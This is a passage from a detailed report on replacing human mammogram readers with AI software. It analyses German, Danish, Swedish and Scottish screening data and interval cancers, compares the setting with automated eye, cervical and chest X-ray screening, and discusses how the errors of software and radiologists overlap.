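MASAI, EDITH and PRISM all keep at least one human reader for every examination. Hernström and colleagues mention another randomised trial (NCT06032390) with a different reading strategy. The paired trial in Córdoba is still the best direct evidence on examinations that no human reads.

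A randomised trial of removing the last reader is feasible but would have to be very large. Suppose one arm has a single reader for low-scoring examinations and the other has none, and that all of the 1.5 cancers per 10,000 women that go unread, as estimated from MASAI, become interval cancers. Interval cancers would then rise from 20 to 21.5 per 10,000. Because this increase is more than a third of a 20 percent margin, the formula gives about 410,000 women per arm, nearly twice as many as in EDITH.

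Randomising only the women with low scores would reduce this number, because interval cancers among women with higher scores add noise but don't help distinguish the two methods. In the Norwegian comparison of software versions, 45 percent of interval cancers had the top score. Excluding those cancers lowers the requirement to about 230,000 screened women per arm, or 460,000 in total, fewer than EDITH plans to enrol.

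## Screening programmes that already run with fewer human readers

Several breast screening programmes started using software in daily work before any randomised trial had reported interval cancers. These programmes cover more women than most trials, and their results include the faults and habits of ordinary practice. But the programmes did not randomly choose which mammograms radiologists would read with software, so other differences between the groups can be mistaken for an effect of the software.

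### Germany: two readers and a label

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, so PRAIM tested the first of the five steps. It is also relevant to later steps, because the software labelled more than half of the examinations as normal and the researchers counted the cancers among them.

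The software, made by the German company Vara, tags the least suspicious 57 percent of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the images without help, and if they find nothing suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and asks for a second look. The alert appeared 2,233 times in the software group. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, recalled 541 of the women and found 204 cancers, or one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but an alert shows only that one radiologist had cleared the examination, and the other may have flagged it.

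Radiologists could choose Vara's viewer or their usual one for each examination. An examination counted as read with software if at least one of its two radiologists used Vara's viewer. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's at first lacked a synchronised zoom. This left the group without software with more suspicious examinations and more cancers. The team learned this from feedback sessions during the study and had to change its analysis plan.

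The new analysis gives most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of landing in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. The choice of analysis makes a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more (5.7 to 30.8% more) |
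| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The switching habit can't explain the unadjusted rise in recalls, because it left the less suspicious examinations in the software group. If the adjustment is right, the radiologists who used the software most would have recalled many women without it.

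Adjusting was necessary, but it makes the main results depend on a statistical model. The team ran the same model in a placebo test, where the true effect was zero. It estimated a difference of 0.8 percent, with an interval from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, so a bias of 10 percent could have gone unnoticed. The model also distinguishes only normal-tagged examinations from all others. Among those others, 3.7 percent in the software group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3 percent in the other group. This gap may reflect differences between sites, which the model takes into account. If it doesn't, the software group had more cancers to find from the start.

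About six in ten of the extra cancers were carcinomas in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8 percent, which could be due to chance. Grade 3 cancers, the most aggressive, fell by 29 percent (1 to 48 percent). Software can't have prevented those cancers within a single screening round, so the fall must be due to chance, leftover bias or missed cancers. With so many subgroups, chance is quite possible, but the archive study from southern Denmark also found fewer grade 3 tumours with software. The planned follow-up of interval cancers should help show which explanation is right.

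#### Cancers behind the normal label

Radiologists found 45 cancers in the 262,055 normal-tagged examinations, or 1 in 5,800. This is about 1 per 10,000 women screened, compared with 3.5 in Córdoba and 1.5 in the early MASAI data. Among normal-tagged examinations, the rate was 1 in 7,700 when at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer and 1 in 4,300 when neither did. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Radiologists may search less carefully after seeing a normal label, as the Córdoba results also suggested. In Vara's viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged examinations and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. But they may also have moved odd-looking normal-tagged examinations to the other viewer, which would contribute to the gap.

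Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. The gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent, and recalls would have been 15 percent lower than with ordinary double reading. Vara's *PRAIM*, an article on the company's website, calls this approach "a practical path forward". The recall figures are a good argument for it. In the software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with a normal tag to find 20 cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six per cancer among the other women.

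The detection figures are a weaker argument because, as in Córdoba, they combine a gain from software support with a loss from unread examinations. The calculation also leaves out any cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the label. Data on interval cancers among these women would reveal some of those missed cancers, but the study had not yet collected it. The study's second author, Stefan Bunk, is chief technology officer of Vara, which reports that 40 percent of Germany's screening centres now use its software.

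### Copenhagen: one reader for two thirds of women

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, removed the second reader from examinations with low AI scores in November 2021. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, describes the change in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. The main evidence beforehand was a simulation on archived mammograms from 114,421 women. It left examinations that Transpara scored below 5 unread and recalled the women with the highest scores directly. Sensitivity was 69.7 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for the radiologists, and false alarms fell by 25 percent. With no radiologists, false alarms would have risen from 2,107 to 5,825.

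The region then introduced a more cautious protocol than the one it had simulated. One radiologist reads each low-scoring examination, two read each of the others with the software's help, and the software cannot recall anyone on its own. In May 2022, less than six months after the start, the programme raised the cut-off for single reading from a score of 5 to 7.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared women screened in the year before AI was introduced with those screened in the year after. The number of readings fell by a third.

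| | Before | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since the previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Here, the women screened with software had gone about five months longer since their last mammogram, so their cancers had more time to grow. If the number of detectable cancers rose in proportion to the wait, the delay alone would have raised detection by 17.5 percent, close to the actual increase of 18 percent. The delay's true effect was probably smaller, because some cancers cause symptoms during the wait and are diagnosed outside screening, so they aren't counted.

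In a breakdown from Vejborg that favours the software, detection among women screened 2.33 to 2.66 years after their last visit rose from 6.4 per 1,000 before the change to 9.6 after it. But only about a quarter of the women in the second period came that soon, and they may have been at higher risk because the programme was giving priority to women who had already had breast cancer.

The fall in recalls is even less convincing. Vejborg reports a recall rate of 2.5 percent in the round from 2018 to 2020, almost the same as the 2.46 percent with software. The rate was 3.09 percent only in the year just before the change. She estimates that assessing one recalled woman takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings, so the time saved depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with the year before the change, the programme avoided about 370 recalls, equivalent to at least 11,000 readings on top of the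 39,000 it saved directly. Compared with the 2018 to 2020 round, it avoided about 26 recalls, equivalent to roughly 1,000 readings.

Other programmes can be misled in the same way by new machines, staff turnover, a different share of first-time attenders or the extra care people take when they know someone is evaluating them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that recalls fell by about a fifth in Denmark but rose by 13 percent in a Spanish programme, and suggests that thresholds and arbitration rules explain such differences. Judging by the Danish figures, the choice of comparison year can affect the result as much as thresholds and arbitration rules do.

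#### The Danish interval cancers

Lauritzen and colleagues later extended the comparison to 270,974 women and added interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 69.7 to 73.3 percent, and the interval cancer ratio, the share of all cancers that surfaced between screens, fell from 30.3 to 26.7 percent (p = 0.049 for both). These are the same result, because the two measures add up to 100 percent. The ratio falls whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of women with an interval cancer stays the same.

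The number of interval cancers per 1,000 women can be worked out from the detection rates, which were 6.5 before the change and 7.8 with software:

- Before: 6.5 × 30.3 / 69.7 = 2.83 per 1,000.
- With software: 7.8 × 26.7 / 73.3 = 2.84 per 1,000.

If all these figures cover the same women, the rate of interval cancers did not change, which is reassuring about removing the second reader. With roughly 325 interval cancers before and 444 after, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 13 percent fewer to 16 percent more, within a 20 percent margin. But screening found an extra 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women without any visible fall in interval cancers, so the Danish data don't yet show that finding these extra cancers helped anyone. Overdiagnosis and the longer gap between screens could both have contributed to this pattern.

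#### What the remaining reader found

By the end of 2022, radiologists reading alone had read 53,438 low-scoring examinations, recalled 215 of the women and found 14 cancers. That is about one cancer per 3,800 examinations, with an upper bound of about 1 in 2,400. Vejborg reports that all 14 were either new or had changed since the previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones, but the software could not. A manufacturer could fix this weakness, and Vara's software already uses earlier images where they exist. A screening programme considering leaving some examinations unread should check whether its own software does too.

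### Stockholm and Aberdeen

Capio Sankt Göran, the Stockholm hospital where the ScreenTrustCAD trial took place, replaced one of its two readers with software in June 2023. Few programmes have had better evidence for this step, because the trial had tested the same arrangement with the same company's product on the hospital's own patients. The remaining radiologist reads without seeing the software's result. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the wait for women fell from five or six weeks to nothing.

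The hospital's performance figures are harder to interpret. Lunit, which makes the software, reports that after one year detection had risen by 15 percent and recalls had fallen by 11 percent. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* gives later figures from a talk by Karin Dembrower, the hospital's head of breast radiology. Detection was up by 12.2 percent and recalls were down by 26 percent, which would raise the share of recalled women who have cancer by about half. AuntMinnie reports that false positives fell from 89.6 to 78 percent. If those percentages are the share of recalled women without cancer, the share with cancer more than doubled, which doesn't match the increase of about half.

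These accounts may cover different periods or use different definitions, and none gives the number of women or a confidence interval. They also make before-and-after comparisons, so they have the same weaknesses as the Danish figures. In 2024 Dembrower expected interval cancer results by June 2025, but Nicholls' account of her talk that September contains none. It does mention that the hospital is turning its attention to reading by software alone. The hospital should have results on interval cancers since June 2023 before it takes that step.

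Aberdeen has been more cautious about what it put into practice. In GEMINI, all women had ordinary double reading, and the software affected care only if it flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled. Arbiters reviewed 1,345 such examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Four of those 11 had already been through arbitration. Most of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds.

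De Vries and colleagues simulated removing a reader for the same women. In their preferred arrangement, the software replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall, and the extra check stays in place. This would find 10.4 percent more cancers than double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. It would cut readings by 31 percent if one arbiter does the extra reviews, but by only 19 percent if three do.

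Because both methods apply to the same women, delays and unusual baselines can't distort this comparison. The team also paused updates to the mammography machines because an earlier update might have affected the software. But a simulation assumes that the first reader would work in the same way without a human partner, and the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not complete. A region could go further by switching its clinics to the new arrangement one at a time, in random order, so that each month's results include women screened under each arrangement.

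### Photographs of diabetic eyes

In other kinds of screening, software has cleared people without a human reader for years. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, has no symptoms until late, but a photograph can show it early. *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) describes a national service that uses such photographs. The service had three levels of human graders, according to *Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases*. The first decided whether there was any retinopathy, the second decided whether the patient needed referral for treatment, and an ophthalmologist confirmed the decision.

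In the early 2010s, Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme gave much of its first-level grading to software. If the program finds no disease and judges the photographs good enough, nobody looks at them. Everything else goes to a human grader. The evidence came mostly from the programme's own images. In a study of 6,722 patients that Philip and colleagues published in 2007, the software detected 90.5 percent of patients with any retinopathy, compared with 86.5 percent for first-level graders. It wrongly flagged about a third of the people without retinopathy, while the graders flagged about 5 percent. A false alarm only meant that a person looked at the photograph, as would have happened without the software, but that many false alarms in mammography would overwhelm the clinics.

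Manual grading was still slightly more accurate overall, because later graders also caught errors. *Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases* cites an estimate that manual grading cost £4,000 for each additional case it found. Breast screening programmes rarely price the extra reader's contribution so explicitly.

Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, tested the Scottish software on 8,271 screening episodes in south London. The software flagged all 192 episodes with the most serious retinopathy, so by the rule of three its true miss rate for such cases was probably below 1.6 percent. It also detected at least 97 percent of the 346 episodes with unusable photographs. Most mammography studies exclude unusable images.

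Scotland can also follow the people the software clears. *Rates of referable eye disease in the Scottish National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a registry that covers over 99 percent of Scots with diagnosed diabetes, and slit-lamp eye examinations for people whose photographs nobody can grade. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* lists the usual checks in mature eye screening programmes, including test sets, measures of agreement between graders, outside inspections and safeguards against losing track of patients. Scotland was still using the automated first level more than ten years after introducing it.

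#### IDx-DR in American clinics

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that uses photographs of the retina to assess whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office can use it, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. The trial behind the decision, which Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre established who had diabetic eye disease, using wider photographs and a retinal scan that the software did not receive.

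Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software caught 173 of them. After correcting for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity was 90.7 percent. The sensitivity target was 85 percent, but the confidence interval went down to 81.8 percent, so the true value could be below the target. The software gave a result for 96 percent of patients.

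Missing one patient in eight would be a poor result if the automated test replaced two expert graders, but many Americans with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. In a randomised trial of 164 young people (Wolf et al., 2024), everyone offered the automated test on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to a specialist. A breast screening programme in which two readers already check every mammogram can't count on a similar benefit.

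Under the authorised use, people with a negative result should return in 12 months, which limits the harm from a missed case if they do. But the United States has no national diabetes registry like Scotland's that would show how many of them had retinopathy that the test missed. The product, now called LumineticsCore, has competitors that also work without a clinician. Uptake has been slow. Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 American insurance claims for automated retinal tests up to mid-2023.

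### Cervical slides

The FDA allowed a machine to screen some cervical smears without a human reader twenty years before IDx-DR, which it described as the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician. In a traditional smear test, a laboratory worker searches a slide with thousands of cells for a few that might turn into cancer. In 1998 the agency approved the AutoPap system, later called FocalPoint, to rank slides by how suspicious they looked. Laboratories could file the least suspicious slides, up to a quarter of the total, without anyone looking at them.

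The approval relied on a trial with about 25,000 slides, in which laboratories compared screening with the machine to their usual practice. American laboratories already had to re-read at least a tenth of the slides that staff had judged negative. As a safeguard, those using the new system had to give a second reading to at least 15 percent of slides, chosen from those the machine ranked as most suspicious. This is a sensible way to find missed disease, but the second readings excluded the slides that the machine had filed without a human reading, so they could not reveal the machine's own misses.

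Britain commissioned a trial of machine-assisted reading in its own laboratories. MAVARIC, which Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011, included about 73,000 cervical samples from women in Greater Manchester. It compared manual reading with two machines that selected parts of each slide for a person to examine. One machine selected 22 fields and the other 10. If those looked normal, the person did not search the rest of the slide. Machine-assisted reading was 8 percent less sensitive for moderate or severe precancer, with a confidence interval from 5 to 11 percent, and only slightly more specific. The researchers advised against introducing machine-assisted reading.

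FocalPoint placed about a fifth of the samples in its no-review group, and the full report of the trial estimated that clearing them unread would have missed fewer than 1 percent of precancers among routine samples. More disease was missed when a person looked only at the areas the machine had selected. A programme that keeps a human reader for safety therefore needs to check what that reader still does.

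A better test eventually made much of the question irrelevant. The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancers, and by the end of 2019 England had switched to testing samples for the virus first. Laboratories there now examine cells only from women who test positive. Many American women still have both tests.

### Chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can issue a final report on a chest X-ray that it classifies as normal. According to the company, a hospital first runs the software on its archive, then has radiologists check the reports it writes before allowing it to work alone. This resembles the archive test and silent reading in Derby, with a supervised stage added.

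In an independent Danish test, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and compared its results with those of expert radiologists. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99 percent), while the original hospital reports had recognised 72 percent. ChestLink missed one of the 617 X-rays with critical findings.

It also cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. Of the 130 X-rays it would have cleared in total, ten, or 1 in 13, were abnormal. That share was high despite a sensitivity of 99 percent because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. The benefit was small, because radiologists would still have had to read more than 90 percent of the X-rays. Both the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal and the share that radiologists must read should be lower where most X-rays are normal, such as in routine health checks.

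European rules require the manufacturer to keep collecting safety data after certification, but its reports for this class of device are not generally public. No national programme links every cleared X-ray to later diagnoses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether hospitals that let the software work alone have missed more or fewer diagnoses than before.

### Why a missed breast cancer is harder to discover

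These precedents differ from mammography mainly in how easily someone can discover and correct a mistake.

| Image | How well it shows the disease | When a miss comes to light | Whether the next screen repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a diabetic eye | Usually well, and a specialist can check the eye itself | Usually at the next photograph, sometimes after loss of sight | Usually, because early disease progresses slowly |
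| Cervical slide | Well if the sample contains the abnormal cells | At the next test, or years later as cancer | Usually, because precancer takes years to become cancer |
| Chest X-ray | Fluid is often plain, but ribs or the heart can hide a small tumour | Within days for an infection, after months for a tumour | No, because most patients have no next screen |
| Mammogram | Dense tissue can hide a cancer completely | Within two or three years, as an interval cancer or at the next screen | Only if the cancer grows slowly |

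An eye screening programme can have specialists examine a random sample of cleared patients and count the missed cases within weeks. A breast screening programme could test cleared women with magnetic resonance imaging, but that would also lead to false alarms and overdiagnosis, so it mostly has to wait for interval cancers to appear.

The next screen is also less of a safeguard in breast screening than in eye screening. Someone with missed early retinopathy will usually still be treatable a year later, but a woman with an aggressive breast cancer may wait two or three years for her next mammogram. The four triple-negative cancers that software missed in the German third-reader study were of this aggressive type. Success with eye photographs is therefore a reason to test software-only reading of mammograms, but it can't replace follow-up of the women screened. Shorter intervals between screens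 would reduce the harm from a missed cancer, but inviting women every year instead of every two would double the number of examinations and use up the human readings that the software had saved.

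## Case reviews of what software misses and what people miss

Because missed breast cancers take so long to surface, a programme needs to know which cancers it would miss without a reader before it removes one. Sensitivity alone doesn't show this, because two readers with the same sensitivity may miss the same cancers, in which case the second adds nothing, or different ones, in which case each finds cancers the other misses.

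### Equal scores, different cancers

Suppose two readers each miss a quarter of cancers (p = 0.25), and the programme finds a cancer whenever either reader flags it. The share that both miss depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. It is 0 if one reader's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same cancers:

missed by both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p) = 0.0625 + ρ × 0.1875

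| Correlation | Missed by both | Out of 80 cancers | Cancers the second reader adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 25% | 20 | 0 |

Errors can be correlated even if the readers share no biases, because some cancers don't show on a mammogram. If a fifth of cancers were invisible and each reader independently missed one in 16 of the rest, each would again miss 25 percent, but the correlation between their errors would be 0.75. A second reader of any kind would then find fewer than four more of the 80 cancers.

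Software and radiologists' errors can be substantially correlated. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Software missed 183 of them on the mammogram and radiologists missed 211. If the errors were independent, both would have missed about 85 of the same cancers, but both missed 145, a correlation of 0.54. Many of these cancers were found by ultrasound or other tests, so the series probably includes more cancers that are invisible on a mammogram than a screening programme would record.

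In the Danish archive study, the first reader and the software at its lower threshold each found 1,301 of 2,041 cancers, but not all the same ones. The first reader's 1,301 were 1,262 cancers found at screening and 39 interval cancers, while the software's were 1,162 and 139. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if at least one human reader flagged it. But the software's misses also overlapped less with the second reader's than the first reader's did, so the software and the second reader together found more cancers than the two human readers. Flags that were right by chance exaggerate this advantage by making the software look more independent than it is.

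Two programs can make similar mistakes, so a second program is not necessarily an independent reader. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares programs from two developers on 120 cancers that both had scored as high risk. Each program marked the wrong place in only one case, which was the same for both. On 120 mammograms of healthy women that both had scored as high risk, about 70 percent of each program's marks were on calcifications, specks of calcium that are usually harmless. Because the researchers chose cases on which the programs agreed, the study can't show how often one program would catch a cancer that the other missed.

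### Interval cancers under review

Reviews of interval cancers show how many cancers software might have caught that people missed. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* reports a tomosynthesis study in which software could have reduced interval cancers by up to a third. Other reviews suggest that a third is close to the upper limit.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined interval cancers from a programme in eastern Switzerland. Three radiologists reread the mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers were. Of the 119 cancer cases that the software could also read, the radiologists judged that 37 looked suspicious enough for further tests and 82 did not.

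The software, ProFound AI, scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. It gave 50 or more to 19 of the 37 suspicious cases and 11 of the other 82. Those 11 are 13.4 percent of the 82, the same as the share of women without cancer who score that high in the manufacturer's reference data. These 11 scores are therefore no evidence for Subelack and colleagues' conclusion that the software can identify some cancers in which radiologists see nothing.

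The 19 are more promising, but radiologists had already discussed 14 of them at the original screening, and nine of those women had further tests that found no cancer. That leaves five of 119 interval cancers that were visible, had a high score and had not been discussed. A score might have led radiologists to recall some of the women they discussed, but for the nine who had further tests, the failure came after the reading.

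Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, also checked whether the software had marked the right place. They reviewed 46 interval cancers from Bergen with a recent version of Transpara. It marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11, and gave the other 19 low scores and no marks. The radiologists, who knew where each cancer was, saw obvious signs in eight cases and subtle ones in 10. Only 10 of the 46 cancers were both visible to the radiologists and correctly marked by the software. At that rate, the same would be true of about four of the 20 interval cancers in the example of 10,000 women, and a radiologist would still have to act on each mark.

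Radiologists don't always recall a woman when the software correctly marks her cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 mammograms that radiologists at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had read with Transpara's help. Eighteen women had an interval cancer. The software had rated eight of their mammograms low risk, marked the wrong place on seven and marked the cancer on three. The radiologists recalled none of those three women, whose mammograms had only an intermediate rating, which about a third of healthy women also received. Archive studies that credit software with catching interval cancers usually assume that a correct mark leads to a recall.

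However, 3 of 18 understates what the software can contribute. If the software's mark had prompted a radiologist to recall a woman, her cancer would count as found at screening and not be among the 18. In addition, nine of the 18 cancers were found by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of women at high risk, so they may not have been visible on a mammogram.

In the English study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the software flagged 25 percent of interval cancers but correctly located only 58 percent of those, or about 15 percent of the total. Across these studies, software located between 15 and 35 percent of interval cancers. A programme that expects software to make up for a missing reader should count only the cancers the software locates.

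### Dense breasts, tumour types and groups of women

Dense breasts contain more glandular and connective tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports how the AI system Transpara performed on 200,000 Norwegian examinations. Its AUC fell from 0.955 for the least dense breasts to 0.857 for the densest, while interval cancers rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000. Its accuracy on cancers found at screening did not differ significantly with density. The decline therefore came mostly from cancers that radiologists had missed too.

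Radiologists also miss cancers more often in dense breasts, according to data from 38.3 million American mammograms reported by Hall (2025) in *Large Mammography Study Examines Contributing Factors with Higher False-Negative Rates*. A second human reader is therefore only a partial remedy. MRI may help more, and the European Society of Breast Imaging recommends it for women with extremely dense breasts.

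The evidence on tumour types conflicts. In the Danish data of Elhakim and colleagues, software found 75 of 207 cancers without oestrogen receptors, which tend to grow fast, compared with 96 for the first reader. It found 1,003 of 1,514 cancers with plenty of these receptors, slightly more than the first reader's 977. The second human reader made up for nearly all of the software's shortfall on the 207 cancers without receptors. Together they found 100, compared with 102 for two human readers.

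In Germany, Lehnen and colleagues found that the same program detected 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which are often hard to see, while the average radiologist detected 7. It detected 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers, compared with 10 for the average radiologist. But in the MASAI trial, radiologists who read with this program's help detected more triple-negative cancers than those in the other arm, so a screening programme that uses the software need not have the same weakness.

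A Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers found a different pattern with another program, Lunit's Insight MMG. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Reliability of mammography analysis*, the program missed 17.2 percent of luminal cancers, which are hormone-sensitive, 14.5 percent of triple-negative cancers and 9 percent of those with the HER2 receptor. It missed 154 cancers in total, more often in younger women. On a second look, radiologists judged 95 of these visible enough to act on. Of those 95, according to AuntMinnie, 56 were in dense tissue, 22 lay outside the areas where breast cancers usually occur, 12 only distorted the surrounding tissue and five showed as faint calcifications. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* adds that radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154, so they had caught roughly 100 that the software missed.

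Tumour size may also affect whether the software or a radiologist misses a cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which Insight MMG and at least one radiologist disagreed. The cancers the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those a radiologist missed had a median size of 21 mm. With so few cases, and products that differ this much, a programme can't use a study of other software to predict which cancers its own will miss.

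Earlier treatment changes how a breast looks on a mammogram. In Baltimore, 21 percent of the women had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip, a small marker left in the breast after a tissue sample. Among women without cancer, the software gave its highest rating to about 6 percent of those with earlier surgery or a clip, compared with 2.7 percent of the others. It rated 37 of the 41 cancers in the surgery or clip group intermediate or high, about the same share as in other women, but marked the tumour in only 33. The software can mark at most two findings per image, so marks on scars and clips may leave none for the tumour. A high score caused by a scar would still send the mammogram to a human reader, but it wouldn't show the reader where to look.

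The Google study found no consistent disadvantage by ethnicity or deprivation, but some groups were too small to judge. Among women of mixed ethnicity, who had 21 cancers, the software failed the non-inferiority test because it found one fewer than the first reader. The researchers estimate that each group needs 150 to 200 cancers for a reliable comparison. At the rate in this study, reaching 150 among women of mixed ethnicity would mean screening about 830,000 women, more than the British trial EDITH will include. The study also left out women who did not return for a later screen and had no recorded cancer, so it may under-represent the women whom screening serves worst.

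### Four kinds of failure

These misses and exclusions differ in how far a person can make up for them.

| Failure | Example | Would a second person have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered misses | Faint tumours with no obvious feature in common | Often |
| A whole class of cancers | Tumours outside the usual areas of the breast | Usually, unless people have the same weakness |
| Images the software can't process | Implants, missing or extra views | Yes, if the system passes them on |
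| A fault that affects a whole batch | The login error in Aberdeen | Yes, because people can read without the software |

The German study suggests that a person can catch most of the software's scattered misses. The software missed 13 cancers, and Lehnen and colleagues calculate that replacing one radiologist would have lost four or five of them, so the remaining radiologist would have caught the other eight or nine.

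Missing an entire class of cancers is far more serious when one product reads for a whole country. Suppose a type of tumour makes up 2 percent of the cancers found at screening. A radiologist who reads 3,000 examinations a year and always misses this type would encounter one about every three years, and the other reader would usually catch it. A country that screens a million women a year finds about 6,000 cancers. If software that always missed this type read all the mammograms alone, it would miss 120 of these cancers a year. The problem would be hard to see in the national total, because a yearly count of 6,000 typically varies by about 77 through chance alone.

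Some countries are already close to relying on one product, though people still read alongside it. ScreenPoint Medical's *AI can act as your second reader for breast cancer screening programmes* puts Transpara's share of breast screening at over 60 percent in Denmark and about 25 percent in Sweden. Using several products would limit the harm from any one product's errors, but only where their errors differ.

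Software often can't process an image. This is safe if the system sends the image to a person, but dangerous if it treats the missing score as a low one. The Swiss team could not run the software on 123 of 242 mammograms because they came from older machines, and the Baltimore team had no software result for 10.5 percent of examinations.

A batch fault can do the most harm in the shortest time. If an error lowered every score for a month at a centre that screens 2,000 women a month, and no one read the low-scoring examinations, about 12 women with detectable cancers could get an all-clear. The risk grows if a whole country uses one product and the same faulty update reaches every centre. Automation may also remove existing safeguards. Eight of the nine English services that Google's researchers interviewed still used paper, which staff valued as a check that women received the right results.

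### What a failure record should contain

Before removing a reader, a programme should use a period of silent reading, as in Derby, to record cases where the software and the readers disagree. At the German rate, it would need to screen about 60,000 women to collect 50 cancers that only the software missed. For each of these cancers, the record should include the software's score, the place it marked, the tumour's size, type and grade, and whether one or both readers flagged it. Radiologists can then look for features the missed cancers share.

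The record should also identify the cancers that the planned arrangement would miss and only people would catch. In the Google simulation, one reader with software found 231 cancers that two readers missed, but missed 40 that they found. Of those 40, 35 were invasive or high-grade. The net gain of 191 strongly supports the software, but the 40 should still be examined. In the Dutch archive study, *AI as an independent second reader*, one reader with software similarly missed 9 of the 291 cancers found at screening but flagged 67 that had been found only later, while the recall rate rose from 2.9 to 5.0 percent.

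Case reviews are more useful when they record what the human reader noticed or knew, such as a symptom or a change since the last mammogram. In the Norwegian review of two programs, radiologists rated 93 percent of the false alarms as normal when they had earlier images to compare, but 58 percent when they did not.

Reviews should report results by age, ethnicity, breast density, earlier surgery and tumour type, with the number of cancers next to every percentage. If one programme has too few cancers in a subgroup, several programmes can pool their records. Until there are enough, finding no difference is not a good reason to remove the human reader for that subgroup.

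The programme needs written rules for sending unusual cases to a person. Implants, missing or extra views, reported symptoms and missing scores are clear candidates. Whether to include earlier surgery and biopsy clips is harder to decide. In Baltimore, women with either accounted for 18 percent of the low-risk ratings, so having people read all their mammograms would lose nearly a fifth of the potential saving in reading work. Radiologists found two cancers among those 2,660 examinations and seven among the other 12,324 with low ratings, too few to show whether the rule is necessary.

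A rule based on breast density has to specify which breast counts, because in the Norwegian data the software put a woman's two breasts in different density categories in 18.5 percent of examinations. Using the denser breast is the safer choice.

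## How people read when software reads beside them

The Córdoba and German results hinted that radiologists can become less careful when software marks a mammogram as normal. Estimates of what a human reader would catch usually ignore this and assume that the person reads as before. A reader who always agrees with the software adds no protection. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reader is deferring to the software, because most mammograms are normal and two independent readers would agree on nearly all of them. Deference has to be measured in the few cases where the software is wrong.

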